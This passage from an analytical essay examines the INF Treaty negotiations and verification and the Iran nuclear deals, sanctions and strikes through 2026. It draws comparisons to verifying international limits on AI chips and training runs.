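NATO responded on 12 December 1979 with the dual-track decision. It would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 slower cruise missiles, while the United States would propose talks on limiting such weapons on both sides. NATO's communiqué (1979) argued that a commitment to deploy was needed to answer the Soviet missiles and to provide a foundation for serious negotiations. NATO would then reconsider how many missiles it needed based on what the talks achieved. According to the European Leadership Network's *The Demise of the INF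 Treaty* (2019), the alliance was willing to "halt, modify or reverse" the deployment in return for a concrete agreement.

Deployment and talks each helped the other. Without new missiles of its own, the West had little to trade for the SS-20s, and the offer of talks made it easier for European governments to accept the missiles despite protests from their own voters. The allies did not all want the same outcome, though. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, quote the historian Oliver Barton's verdict that arms control was "the price, not the prize" for Britain, which mainly wanted the new missiles.

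In Schelling's terms this was compellence, since NATO wanted the Soviet Union to limit SS-20s that were already in place. NATO made its threat four years before its own new missiles were due to arrive, which gave Moscow time to negotiate but also time to hope that European protesters would stop the deployment without any Soviet concessions. The decision also contained an assurance of the kind Pauly recommends, because NATO could cancel or withdraw the missiles if the Soviet Union agreed to limits. But Soviet leaders saw the decision as a threatening escalation of the arms race, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, and some felt they now had nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan.

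### The zero option and the walkout

On 18 November 1981, President Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. This "zero option" asked Moscow to scrap weapons it already had in exchange for the cancellation of weapons not yet deployed. Hardliners in the Pentagon liked it, and many people suspected this was because Moscow would refuse. Reagan himself probably meant it. Gassert and colleagues describe a growing view among historians that he consistently wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

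The Soviet side wanted to count British and French missiles and American aircraft, but exempt Soviet missiles in Asia. Kühn's *Back to the Future* calls the talks of 1981 to 1983 completely fruitless because both sides stuck to their maximum positions.

In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, tried to get around those positions with a compromise they worked out while walking in the mountains near Geneva. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, the Soviet ones for SS-20s and the American ones for cruise missiles. The United States would give up the Pershing II, and the Soviet Union would freeze its SS-20s in Asia. Both governments rejected the compromise. Reagan did not want to give up the Pershing II, a fast missile, while the Soviet Union kept fast missiles of its own, and Moscow still opposed any new American missiles in Europe.

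The first American missiles arrived in West Germany in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. At that point the threat of 1979 had failed, because the SS-20s were still there and nobody was negotiating about them.

In January 1985 Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko agreed to restart arms talks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington disarmament group, points out that the Americans called this a continuation of the old talks and the Soviets called it a new negotiation. This let Moscow return without openly reversing its walkout. Moscow had reason to return because the walkout had not stopped the deployments and because it wanted to limit the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for defences against missiles, partly in space, that Reagan had announced in March 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev did not take power until March 1985,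 so his change of policy cannot explain why the talks resumed.

### How the Soviet position moved

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in stages, beginning with intermediate-range missiles in Europe and half of the long-range ones. The plan came from the Soviet General Staff. Savranskaya and Blanton report that its drafters expected the Americans to refuse, and thought that if they accepted, the Soviet Union would benefit from its larger conventional forces. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than the drafters did. Reagan's reply in February dealt only with the intermediate-range missiles.

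At his summit with Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev stopped asking for British and French weapons to be counted. He agreed to remove all Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe and keep only 100 warheads on such missiles in Asia. But he insisted on a package that included limits on SDI. Reagan would not accept those limits, and the summit ended without a deal.

The package lasted four more months, until 26 February 1987, when the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately. By then Soviet scientists had helped persuade Gorbachev that SDI was unlikely to work. The day before the decision, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev had sent him a memorandum that drew mainly on American politics. Yakovlev argued that if Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range weapons while Reagan was in office, he needed a smaller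 one soon. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), Yakovlev also argued that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear tests and a bold offer would limit the damage to its image in Europe. Reagan needed a success too, because a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had badly weakened him.

In April Shultz went to Moscow and asked for shorter-range missiles to be part of the deal, including the Oka, a new Soviet missile that its makers had tested only to 400 kilometres. Otherwise, he said, the United States would have to deploy similar missiles in Europe. The Americans had some reason to insist on the Oka, since Soviet officials privately knew that a modified version could fly 600 kilometres. Gorbachev agreed to Shultz's request. He had kept Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, out of the room until they turned to other weapons.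 The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". At the end of May a West German amateur pilot flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov.

In July the Soviet Union gave up its missiles in Asia as well. One American negotiator told ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomacy, that his side had come to favour a worldwide ban partly for the sake of its Asian allies. A worldwide ban also made verification easier, because inspectors would not have to work out whether a particular SS-20 was legal.

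That left 72 Pershing IA missiles belonging to West Germany, which was not a party to the talks. The United States refused to negotiate about an ally's weapons, but the Soviet Union insisted that they be dealt with. On 26 August Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them once the superpowers had scrapped theirs. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987.

### What the inspectors could see

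By the spring of 1987 the Soviet Union was offering inspections "anytime anywhere", which was more than the United States would accept. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security applied to the United States too. The final treaty let inspectors visit listed sites under detailed rules.

The two governments first exchanged data on how many missiles, launchers and pieces of support equipment each had and where it kept them. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* counts 133 declared Soviet sites in three countries and 34 American ones in six. Each side updated its figures every six months and reported any move within 48 hours of completing it. In 1988 inspectors visited the sites to check the baseline figures. After that, each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

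Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed. They gave 72 hours' notice before entering the country and stayed at the site until the work was finished, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes leading the American team at the first destruction of a Soviet missile. His inspectors were measuring an SS-20 in its canister when it began to rain, and several climbed into it to keep dry.

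Inspectors continuously monitored two factory gates, with Americans living at Votkinsk in Russia and Soviets at Magna in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled the SS-20, so negotiators needed the factory sensor described earlier. The Americans also had to tell the permitted missiles apart from SS-20s at their bases. Up to six times a year, they could ask the Soviets to open the shelter roofs within six hours and display the missiles for satellites.

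By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles:

| Range | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 km | 889, including 654 SS-20s | 677 (234 Pershing IIs and 443 cruise missiles) |
| 500 to 1,000 km | 957, including 239 Okas | 169 Pershing IAs |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The treaty required both sides to reach the same ceiling, 180 warheads on deployed intermediate-range missiles, within 29 months. Equal cuts at each step would have preserved the Soviet Union's lead until near the end, because it had more to destroy. The treaty did not require either side to destroy the warheads. Gassert and colleagues estimate that the weapons it covered made up only 3 to 4 per cent of existing nuclear arsenals.

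### Whether the missiles produced the treaty

Edward Rowny, an American arms negotiator, thought after Reykjavik that six years of "firmness and patience" were beginning to produce results. The best evidence for this view comes from Gorbachev, who called the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple" while preparing for that summit. Soviet officials said it could reach its targets in five to eight minutes. NATO's experts said 15 to 20, partly because they counted from launch and the Soviet side needed about ten minutes to confirm a launch. Gorbachev wanted the missiles gone, and NATO would have had none to remove if it had not deployed them. He also told his aides that without compromise the Soviet Union would be "pulled into an arms race beyond our power", according to the Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik*.

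The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. The Pershings were a threat from late 1983, but the Soviet position changed markedly only in 1986. Gorbachev's predecessors faced the same missiles and refused to give way. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that "Reagan's belligerence backfired". If military pressure had been enough, the generals would probably have been the keenest on a deal. They did want the Pershings removed, but Gorbachev had to bypass them to include the Oka.

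Savranskaya and Blanton also find that Soviet military planners had concluded by the mid-1970s that they could not usefully fight a nuclear war in Europe. NATO's decision came later, so it cannot have caused this change. If anything, the tension between 1979 and 1983 kept the new thinking within the General Staff. The two historians give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who wanted to end the arms race for the sake of the Soviet economy and had learned to trust Reagan. They could not use the General Staff's archives, which remain closed, and they rely partly on memoirs by men still arguing about who had conceded the Oka missile.

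The treaty most likely needed both the Pershing deployment and Gorbachev. Gorbachev might have cut the SS-20s anyway to save money, but without the Pershings he would have had much less reason to want a treaty about them. Without Gorbachev, both sides would probably have kept their missiles for years. Shultz's threat in April 1987 to match the Oka is a small example of the two working together, since it moved a leader who already wanted an agreement. NATO could not have counted on Gorbachev when it planned the deployment, and it could not pressure the Soviet Union the way stronger states later pressured Iran.

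### How it ended

The inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided, ten years after the last missile was destroyed. From then on each side had to rely on satellites and its own intelligence. Russian officials were already growing unhappy with the treaty. In 2007 Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov called it a grave mistake and complained that only Russia and the United States were forbidden to have such missiles. Kühn thinks he was referring to China, which was building missiles that Russia could not match on land.

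In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and replied that American missile-defence launchers in Romania and Poland could fire cruise missiles too. SWP, a German foreign-policy institute, describes the Russian charges as questions of how to interpret the treaty, whereas the American charge depended on how far a particular missile could fly. Inspectors might have helped determine the range, but they no longer had any right to visit. The treaty's commission for such disputes met in November 2016 for the first time in more than 13 years, but settled nothing.

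President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russian violations. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty lapsed six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

China's part in this is harder to measure. China gained from the treaty, which stopped two rivals from building missiles that it could build freely, so it was not a spoiler in the usual sense. But the treaty became less useful to both members as China built more missiles. Obama accused Russia of violating the treaty but stayed in it. Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, was worried about China and wanted to leave, which suggests that Russia's violation alone might not have been enough to make the United States leave. However, Bolton had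 opposed arms control agreements for years and might have wanted to leave this one whatever China did.

### Missiles, chips and models

Like the INF missiles, AI chips come from a small number of factories, but there are millions of chips, while the INF inspectors had only a few thousand missiles to count at 167 sites. Giving up finished AI models would be even harder to verify, because nobody can prove that the last copy of a file is gone in the way that an inspector can watch a missile burn. An AI agreement modelled on this treaty would therefore have to require the parties to give up chips or future training runs.

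Cheating would also have gained either side very little. A few hidden SS-20s would have added little to the arsenal of a country that still had more than 95 per cent of its nuclear weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's model, with the numbers used earlier, a ban on a weapon worth 20 or less to the cheat would need no inspectors. A secret training run could be worth far more than that if it gave one side a decisive lead, and 20 visits a year would then probably be too few.

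The missiles changed slowly as well. The SS-20 that Gorbachev gave up in 1987 was much the same weapon that had alarmed Schmidt ten years earlier, so the negotiators could break off talks for more than a year and come back to the same problem. But AI developers release better models every few months. If a government threatened today to deploy an AI system in four years unless its rival agreed to limits, neither side would know what it was bargaining over.

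A dual-track threat would also be harder to withdraw in AI. NATO had no other use for the Pershing II and lost little by scrapping it. Suppose the United States threatened to build a huge number of new data centres unless China accepted a cap on training. American companies want to build them anyway, so China would have good reason to doubt that they would stop if it agreed.

The INF negotiators also had few owners to deal with, since two governments controlled nearly all the missiles that mattered. Even so, 72 West German missiles delayed the treaty. Today, private companies make most of the leading AI chips and models. The United States and China could still leave smaller AI powers out of a deal, as Gorbachev left out Britain and France. That would be safe for as long as those powers stayed small. China, which was also outside the INF treaty, later built a large missile force.

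## Iran, where sanctions came before, during and after a deal

In the missile talks of the 1980s, each superpower could threaten the other with nuclear weapons. Iran has no nuclear weapons and its economy is much smaller than America's, so the United States and its allies could put far more pressure on it than they could on Moscow. Over two decades they have tried sanctions, sabotage and bombing to restrain its nuclear programme. Iran accepted its most detailed limits in 2015, in a deal that lifted many of the sanctions. The United States left the deal three years later.

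### From suspension to sanctions

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders, raise that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for power-station fuel, or to about 90 per cent for a bomb. Because the same machines can do both, Iran's rivals could doubt its claim that the programme was peaceful. Iran had obtained its first centrifuge designs from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

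In October 2003 Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and give more access to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The UN had not yet imposed sanctions, but Iran faced the threat of them, and an American army had just conquered neighbouring Iraq. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Iran also halted its weapon design work that autumn.

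The suspension broke down over what should replace it. In March 2005 Iran proposed to start with about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection. The United States would not accept any enrichment. In August the Europeans offered trade and help with reactors if Iran gave up making its own fuel. Iran restarted part of its programme that month, and by early 2006 it was enriching again with a test line of 164 centrifuges.

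The UN Security Council passed four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010, aimed mostly at nuclear and missile supplies. The financial measures that the United States and Europe added did much more damage. From 2012 the United States threatened to exclude foreign banks from its financial system if they dealt with Iran's central bank, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than a million in 2013. Yet Iran went from 164 centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013.

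### The concession made in Oman

In July 2012 two American officials secretly met Iranian diplomats in Oman. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a second delegation there in March 2013 and told the Iranians that President Obama would consider letting Iran keep a small enrichment programme under strict limits. In June Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted. In November Iran reached an interim deal in Geneva with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

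That deal put the American concession in writing. The Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action* shows that a final settlement was to include "a mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits". In the meantime Iran stopped enriching above 5 per cent, diluted or converted its uranium enriched to 20 per cent, installed no more centrifuges and let inspectors into its two enrichment plants every day. In return it received about $7 billion of relief, much of it its own frozen oil money, released in instalments. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place, so the United States kept most of its leverage for negotiating the final deal.

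Supporters of sanctions are partly right that sanctions brought Iran into negotiations. They cut the Iranian government's revenue, helped Rouhani win the election, and gave the United States a valuable concession to offer. But Iran had wanted a limited programme in 2005 and still wanted one in 2013, and years of growing economic pain had not persuaded it to accept zero enrichment. The United States, not Iran, changed its position on enrichment. Rouhani's election cannot explain how the talks began either, because the Oman meetings started almost a year earlier.

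Accepting some enrichment probably made an agreement possible, and the sanctions probably made its limits tighter. Without the sanctions, Iran would have had little reason to dismantle two-thirds of its centrifuges, as it did after 2015. But Iran also added centrifuges while Western governments held out. If they had accepted some enrichment in 2005, they would have been trying to hold Iran to about 3,000 machines, a sixth of what it had by 2013, though nobody can know whether Iran would have stopped there.

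### A year's warning

Iran and the six powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015. It runs to 159 pages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Key Components of the JCPOA*. Iran accepted limits and inspections, and in return the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* promised "the comprehensive lifting of all UN Security Council sanctions" and of other sanctions related to the nuclear programme.

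The American negotiators planned the limits around breakout time, the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, roughly 28 kilograms at 90 per cent. Enrichment on this scale took large plants. Turning that uranium into a weapon would take longer, but a state could do it in a workshop that inspectors might never find.

The table compares Iran's programme before the limits, under them, and just before the attacks of June 2025. The stockpile figures for 2025 come from the newspaper *Asharq Al-Awsat*'s (2026) account of the IAEA's latest report, and the breakout times are American estimates.

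| | Before the limits | Under the 2015 agreement | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Stockpile | about 10,000 kg, nearly all at 5 per cent or below | 300 kg | 440.9 kg at 60 per cent, and about 8,600 kg of low-enriched uranium |
| Centrifuges installed | about 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | about 20,000, many of them faster models |
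| Breakout time | two to three months | about a year | probably less than a week |

A country with a large stock of low-enriched uranium has already done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Making 28 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment work, and about 73 per cent of that work is done by the time the uranium reaches 3.67 per cent enrichment.

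A rough calculation reproduces the official estimates, assuming that each of Iran's basic centrifuges does 0.9 units of enrichment work a year. In 2013 Iran was running about 10,000 of them and had plenty of low-enriched uranium, so it needed only another 1,460 units of work to make enough material for a bomb, which would have taken about two months. Under the agreement it could run 5,060. Its permitted stock would have provided about a quarter of the material for a bomb, and it would have had to make the rest from natural uranium. In total this would have taken about 4,400 units of work, or nearly twelve months, without counting the time needed to rearrange the machines.

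Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Starting with 60 per cent material, even the 5,060 old centrifuges could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about five days, so a limit on centrifuges alone would have been of little use.

Analysts can estimate a warning time for AI chips in a similar way. A developer with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With 100,000 chips, it would need 29 days. But a cap on chips weakens as training methods improve, whereas the work needed to enrich a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium stays the same. If better methods halved the FLOP needed for a given capability every year, a cap that gave a year's warning at signing would give only three months' warning two years later.

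The Iranian limits also had end dates. Most limits on centrifuges were to last ten years, and those on enrichment level and stockpile 15 years, although inspectors would monitor uranium production for 25 years. Critics, led by Israel, said Iran could wait for the limits to expire and then legally build an industrial-scale programme. Defenders answered that bombing would delay the programme for less time than the deal, and that a future US president would have all the options available in 2015 and know much more about the programme.

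### Getting inspectors in, and sanctions back

Inspectors could visit Natanz daily, but they also needed a way into sites that Iran had not declared. If the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work at such a site, it had to tell Iran why and ask for an explanation. If the agency was not satisfied, it could request access in writing. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on a visit or another way to settle the matter. If they failed, a Joint Commission of Iran, the six powers and the European Union had 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 days to do it.

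Five of the commission's eight votes were enough to overrule Iran. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together had five, so they could do this even if Russia and China sided with Iran.

Supporters said that Iran could not remove every trace of uranium from a building in 24 days. Critics replied that it could easily remove computers, or equipment for tests that use no uranium. The procedure did not exempt military bases, but Iran had not accepted routine monitoring there and its leaders said that they would keep inspectors out. The commission could not force anyone to open a gate. If Iran refused, the other parties could bring back the sanctions through a procedure called snapback:

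1. A party that thought another was breaking the agreement complained to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to settle the matter.
2. Foreign ministers could take another 15 days. A three-member advisory board could also give a non-binding opinion within 15 days, and the commission then had 5 days to consider it.
3. If this failed and the complaining party thought the breach serious, it could stop keeping its own commitments and notify the UN Security Council.
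4. The Council had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions. Without one, the old UN sanctions returned automatically.

Russia or China could normally veto new UN sanctions. Under the deal's snapback provision, the Security Council had to vote to keep sanctions relief in place, so the United States, Britain or France could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution. Wichita Liberty's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a short summary of the deal, notes that any single party could use this provision to undo the whole deal.

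Snapback worked badly against small violations, because it brought back all the old UN sanctions at once. If Iran exceeded its stockpile limit by a few kilograms, the other parties had to choose between wrecking the deal and overlooking the breach. Schelling advised states testing a commitment to begin with violations that small. Snapback was also due to expire on 18 October 2025.

### When threats and deals work

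There is reason to be careful about treating Iran's growing stock of centrifuges as evidence that sanctions fail. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that a government willing to give in will usually do so when threatened, before sanctions are imposed. The cases that reach sanctions are therefore mostly those in which the target has already decided to resist. Drezner found that many attempts at economic coercion end with the threat, and that these bring larger concessions than attempts that lead to sanctions.

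Nicholas Miller applied this idea to nuclear programmes in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s Congress passed laws threatening to cut off aid to countries that imported or exported the technology for making bomb material. Miller argues that countries dependent on the United States have since been deterred from seeking nuclear weapons, so the countries that still seek them have little American trade or aid to lose. Sanctions usually fail against these countries for the same reason.

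Iran is a good example because the United States had cut off nearly all trade with it by the mid-1990s. Iran suspended enrichment in 2003, when UN sanctions were only a threat, and expanded it after the UN imposed them. This comparison is not a fair test, because Iran had very few centrifuges to suspend in 2003, and by 2010 the UN was asking it to shut down thousands. The research also does not show that a government can rely on threats alone, because nobody will believe its threats for long if it never carries them out.

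Bas and Coe, in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), conclude that a deal to stop a state from pursuing nuclear weapons is possible only if costly conflict would otherwise follow. A deal is most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success. The threat of sanctions can hold a state to an early deal, but a late deal needs the threat of immediate conflict and must also offer the state more. Deals are less likely in between, probably because sanctions have become too weak to hold the state to one and an attack does not yet seem urgent enough for the threat to be believable.

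Bas and Coe add that a state expecting a generous late deal will turn down an early one. In an invented example, an early deal is worth 20 to the state, a late one is worth 50, and waiting reduces its payoff by 5. If the state thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the late deal, waiting is worth 0.6 × 50 − 5 = 25, so it refuses the early offer. If it thinks the chance is only 40 per cent, waiting is worth 15, so it accepts.

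The timing fits Iran fairly well. It suspended enrichment in 2003, made no deal while its programme was growing, and reached one when breakout was two or three months away and Israel was threatening to attack. The late deal was also more generous, allowing 5,060 working centrifuges when the Europeans had offered none in 2005. But Iran seems to have refused the earlier offer because it wanted to keep enriching, and there is little sign that it was holding out for a better one.

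### The American withdrawal

Opponents began working against the agreement before it was finished. In March 2015 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, spoke against it in the US Congress, and 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it with the stroke of a pen. The senators were right, because Obama did not have the votes for a treaty and made the deal as a political commitment instead. In Iran the Revolutionary Guards, a military force that had made money from smuggling under sanctions, tested ballistic missiles a few months after the deal. The tests broke none of the deal's nuclear limits, but they helped its American critics. In January 2018 Israeli agents stole Iran's archive of past weapons work, and Netanyahu presented it publicly that April.

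President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. His renewed sanctions also threatened foreign companies, so European firms left Iran even though their governments still supported the deal. In 2020 his administration tried to trigger snapback, the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, but most of the Security Council replied that the United States had lost that right by leaving.

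Snapback was a way to punish Iran, but Iran had no comparable way to punish the United States. It could only stop complying. It waited a year after the US withdrawal, then exceeded the deal's limits in steps, starting with the stockpile limit in mid-2019. It was enriching uranium to 20 per cent by January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April.

In talks in Vienna in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that the next American president would not leave the deal again, which President Biden could not give. The talks also ran into disputes over uranium traces at undeclared sites and the American listing of the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organization. But the withdrawal had made every later American promise less credible. If Iran thinks sanctions relief is half as likely to last, the United States has to offer roughly twice as much of it, or offer benefits it cannot take back.

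Even moving cash abroad may not ensure that Iran can use it. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, the United States let $6 billion of Iran's money move from South Korea to Qatar. Weeks later, after Hamas attacked Israel, the United States and Qatar agreed to withhold the money. American negotiators had their own reasons for distrust, because Iran had hidden a nuclear plant at Natanz until 2002 and a second, dug into a mountain at Fordow, until 2009.

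### The argument over maximum pressure

Trump called his sanctions policy "maximum pressure" and revived it in February 2025. Its supporters say the 2015 agreement only postponed an Iranian bomb while its sanctions relief paid for militias across the Middle East. Renewed sanctions cut Iran's oil exports from about 2.5 million barrels a day to well under a million. Supporters add that most of the dangerous enrichment happened after January 2021, when Biden was enforcing the sanctions less strictly and China was buying more Iranian oil. In March 2025 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, agreed to new talks, reportedly after advisers warned him that war and economic crisis could bring down the government.

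Critics point out that the 2018 campaign never produced the better deal Trump had promised. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, issued twelve demands, covering missiles and militias as well as enrichment. Pauly advises tying each punishment to one demand, but Iran could not tell which concession would bring which relief. Iran began exceeding the nuclear deal's limits in 2019, when the pressure was near its height and Biden was not yet president.

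On this evidence, maximum pressure hurt Iran much more than it restrained its nuclear programme. Iran's response in 2019 and 2020 makes it doubtful that stricter enforcement after 2021 would eventually have worked. The return to talks in 2025 is better evidence for the policy, though by then Trump was also openly threatening war.

Trump gave Iran 60 days to reach an agreement. When talks began in Oman on 12 April 2025, Iran reportedly offered to temporarily lower its uranium enrichment back to 3.67 per cent in exchange for permission to sell oil and access to its frozen funds. The American negotiators later insisted that Iran stop enriching uranium entirely. Israel attacked on 13 June, just after the 60 days ran out and two days before the next round of talks.

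### What sabotage and bombing did

This was the first open attack on Iran's enrichment plants, but there had been secret ones. Around 2009 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, got into the control system at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 machines. Iran replaced them within months and then produced more enriched uranium than before. The IAEA's cameras kept running and filmed workers carrying out broken machines, so the inspectors lost no knowledge of the programme because of Stuxnet.

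In April 2021, while diplomats were meeting in Vienna, an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged many centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel and responded by enriching uranium to 60 per cent for the first time. That June, an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj destroyed an IAEA camera. Iran removed the other cameras there and did not let the agency replace them for about six months, saying that the saboteurs might have used them. Whether or not they had, this is the kind of fear that Coe and Vaynman expect to make a state refuse inspectors.

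The bombing of June 2025 did far more physical damage. Israel killed nuclear scientists and military commanders, and on 22 June the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one, whose condition nobody outside Iran knows, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Pentagon estimated that it had set the programme back by up to two years.

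Before the attacks, inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost every day. By November 2026 Iran had still not let them return to any of the sites bombed in 2025. *Asharq Al-Awsat* reports that the IAEA has been unable to track Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent for over a year and cannot say where it is. In March the agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, said that much of it was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Diplomats believe that the same tunnels, which were among the targets, contain a plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025 and whose condition is unknown. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant the next day, when the bombing began.

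Nobody outside Iran can now estimate with any confidence its breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. If Iran could reach its uranium already enriched to 60 per cent and had 500 old centrifuges running, it would need about seven weeks. If the bombing buried that uranium for good, it might need years. A supporter of the strikes could fairly say that good information is little comfort when a rival is less than a week from having enough uranium for a bomb. But the United States and Israel now have to decide whether to attack again without knowing what is left of Iran's programme. A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project could also end up knowing less about it than before.

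### Snapback, a second war and a memorandum

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback mechanism on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. They offered a delay if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. In Cairo, Iran agreed some terms for inspections with the IAEA, but these did not satisfy the three countries. The Security Council did not pass a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, and UN sanctions returned at the end of September.

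Snapback worked as its drafters intended, since Russia and China could not block it. But both called the restored sanctions invalid, and China was the main buyer of Iran's oil. American sanctions had already done most of the economic damage, so the UN sanctions added little. Iran responded by dropping the Cairo arrangement, which was an immediate setback for inspectors.

New talks between the United States and Iran began in February 2026, during the biggest American military build-up in the region since 2003. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Khamenei. Iran had been attacked twice in nine months while negotiating, which made it very hard to believe that talking would keep it safe. In Bas and Coe's terms, the threat of immediate conflict can enforce a late deal only if the target expects that accepting the deal will prevent the conflict.

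Iran also applied pressure by obstructing shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. After a ceasefire in April, the United States blockaded Iranian ports, and in June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war.

The memorandum gave Iran substantial benefits immediately. Treene, Liptak and Salem print its 14 points in *US releases official agreement with Iran*. The United States would begin lifting the blockade immediately, allow Iran to sell oil and release its frozen funds, while Iran would reopen the strait. They would then have 60 days to negotiate a final deal. Iran agreed to at least dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, on a schedule still to be negotiated. The parties left enrichment itself for later talks.

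Each side had reason to doubt the other's commitments. The United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), so a president could reimpose them. Iran promised to keep its nuclear programme in its current state until the final deal, but inspectors did not know what that state was. The parties also wanted the Security Council to endorse the final deal in a binding resolution. The Council had also endorsed the 2015 agreement and attached its text to *UNSC Res 2231* (2015), but Trump still withdrew from the agreement.

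By 1 July negotiators in Doha were arguing again about shipping and frozen funds, which they had supposedly settled two weeks earlier, according to Reuters' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Fighting resumed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. By late August Trump had lost interest in reviving the memorandum on its original terms and preferred economic pressure, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

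Since then the two governments have mostly argued about who should move first. In September Iran proposed a seven-day plan in which the United States would act first and Iran would then open the strait and begin talks. Fakti.bg's *Iran keeps plan to reopen the Strait of Hormuz on the table* reports that mediators shortened this to two days, and that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said two hours might be enough. But in every version the United States goes first. Iran wants the blockade lifted, sanctions eased and its money released before it gives up its hold on the strait, which is now its best leverage.

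Mediators from Qatar and Pakistan had proposed capping enrichment at 3.67 per cent again, according to reports in early November. Iran's Foreign Ministry denied that it was discussing nuclear matters at all, according to *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports. Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate the stockpile and never resume enrichment, according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*. Also in November, Araghchi asked what an agreement would be worth "if it is violated two months later and war resumes".

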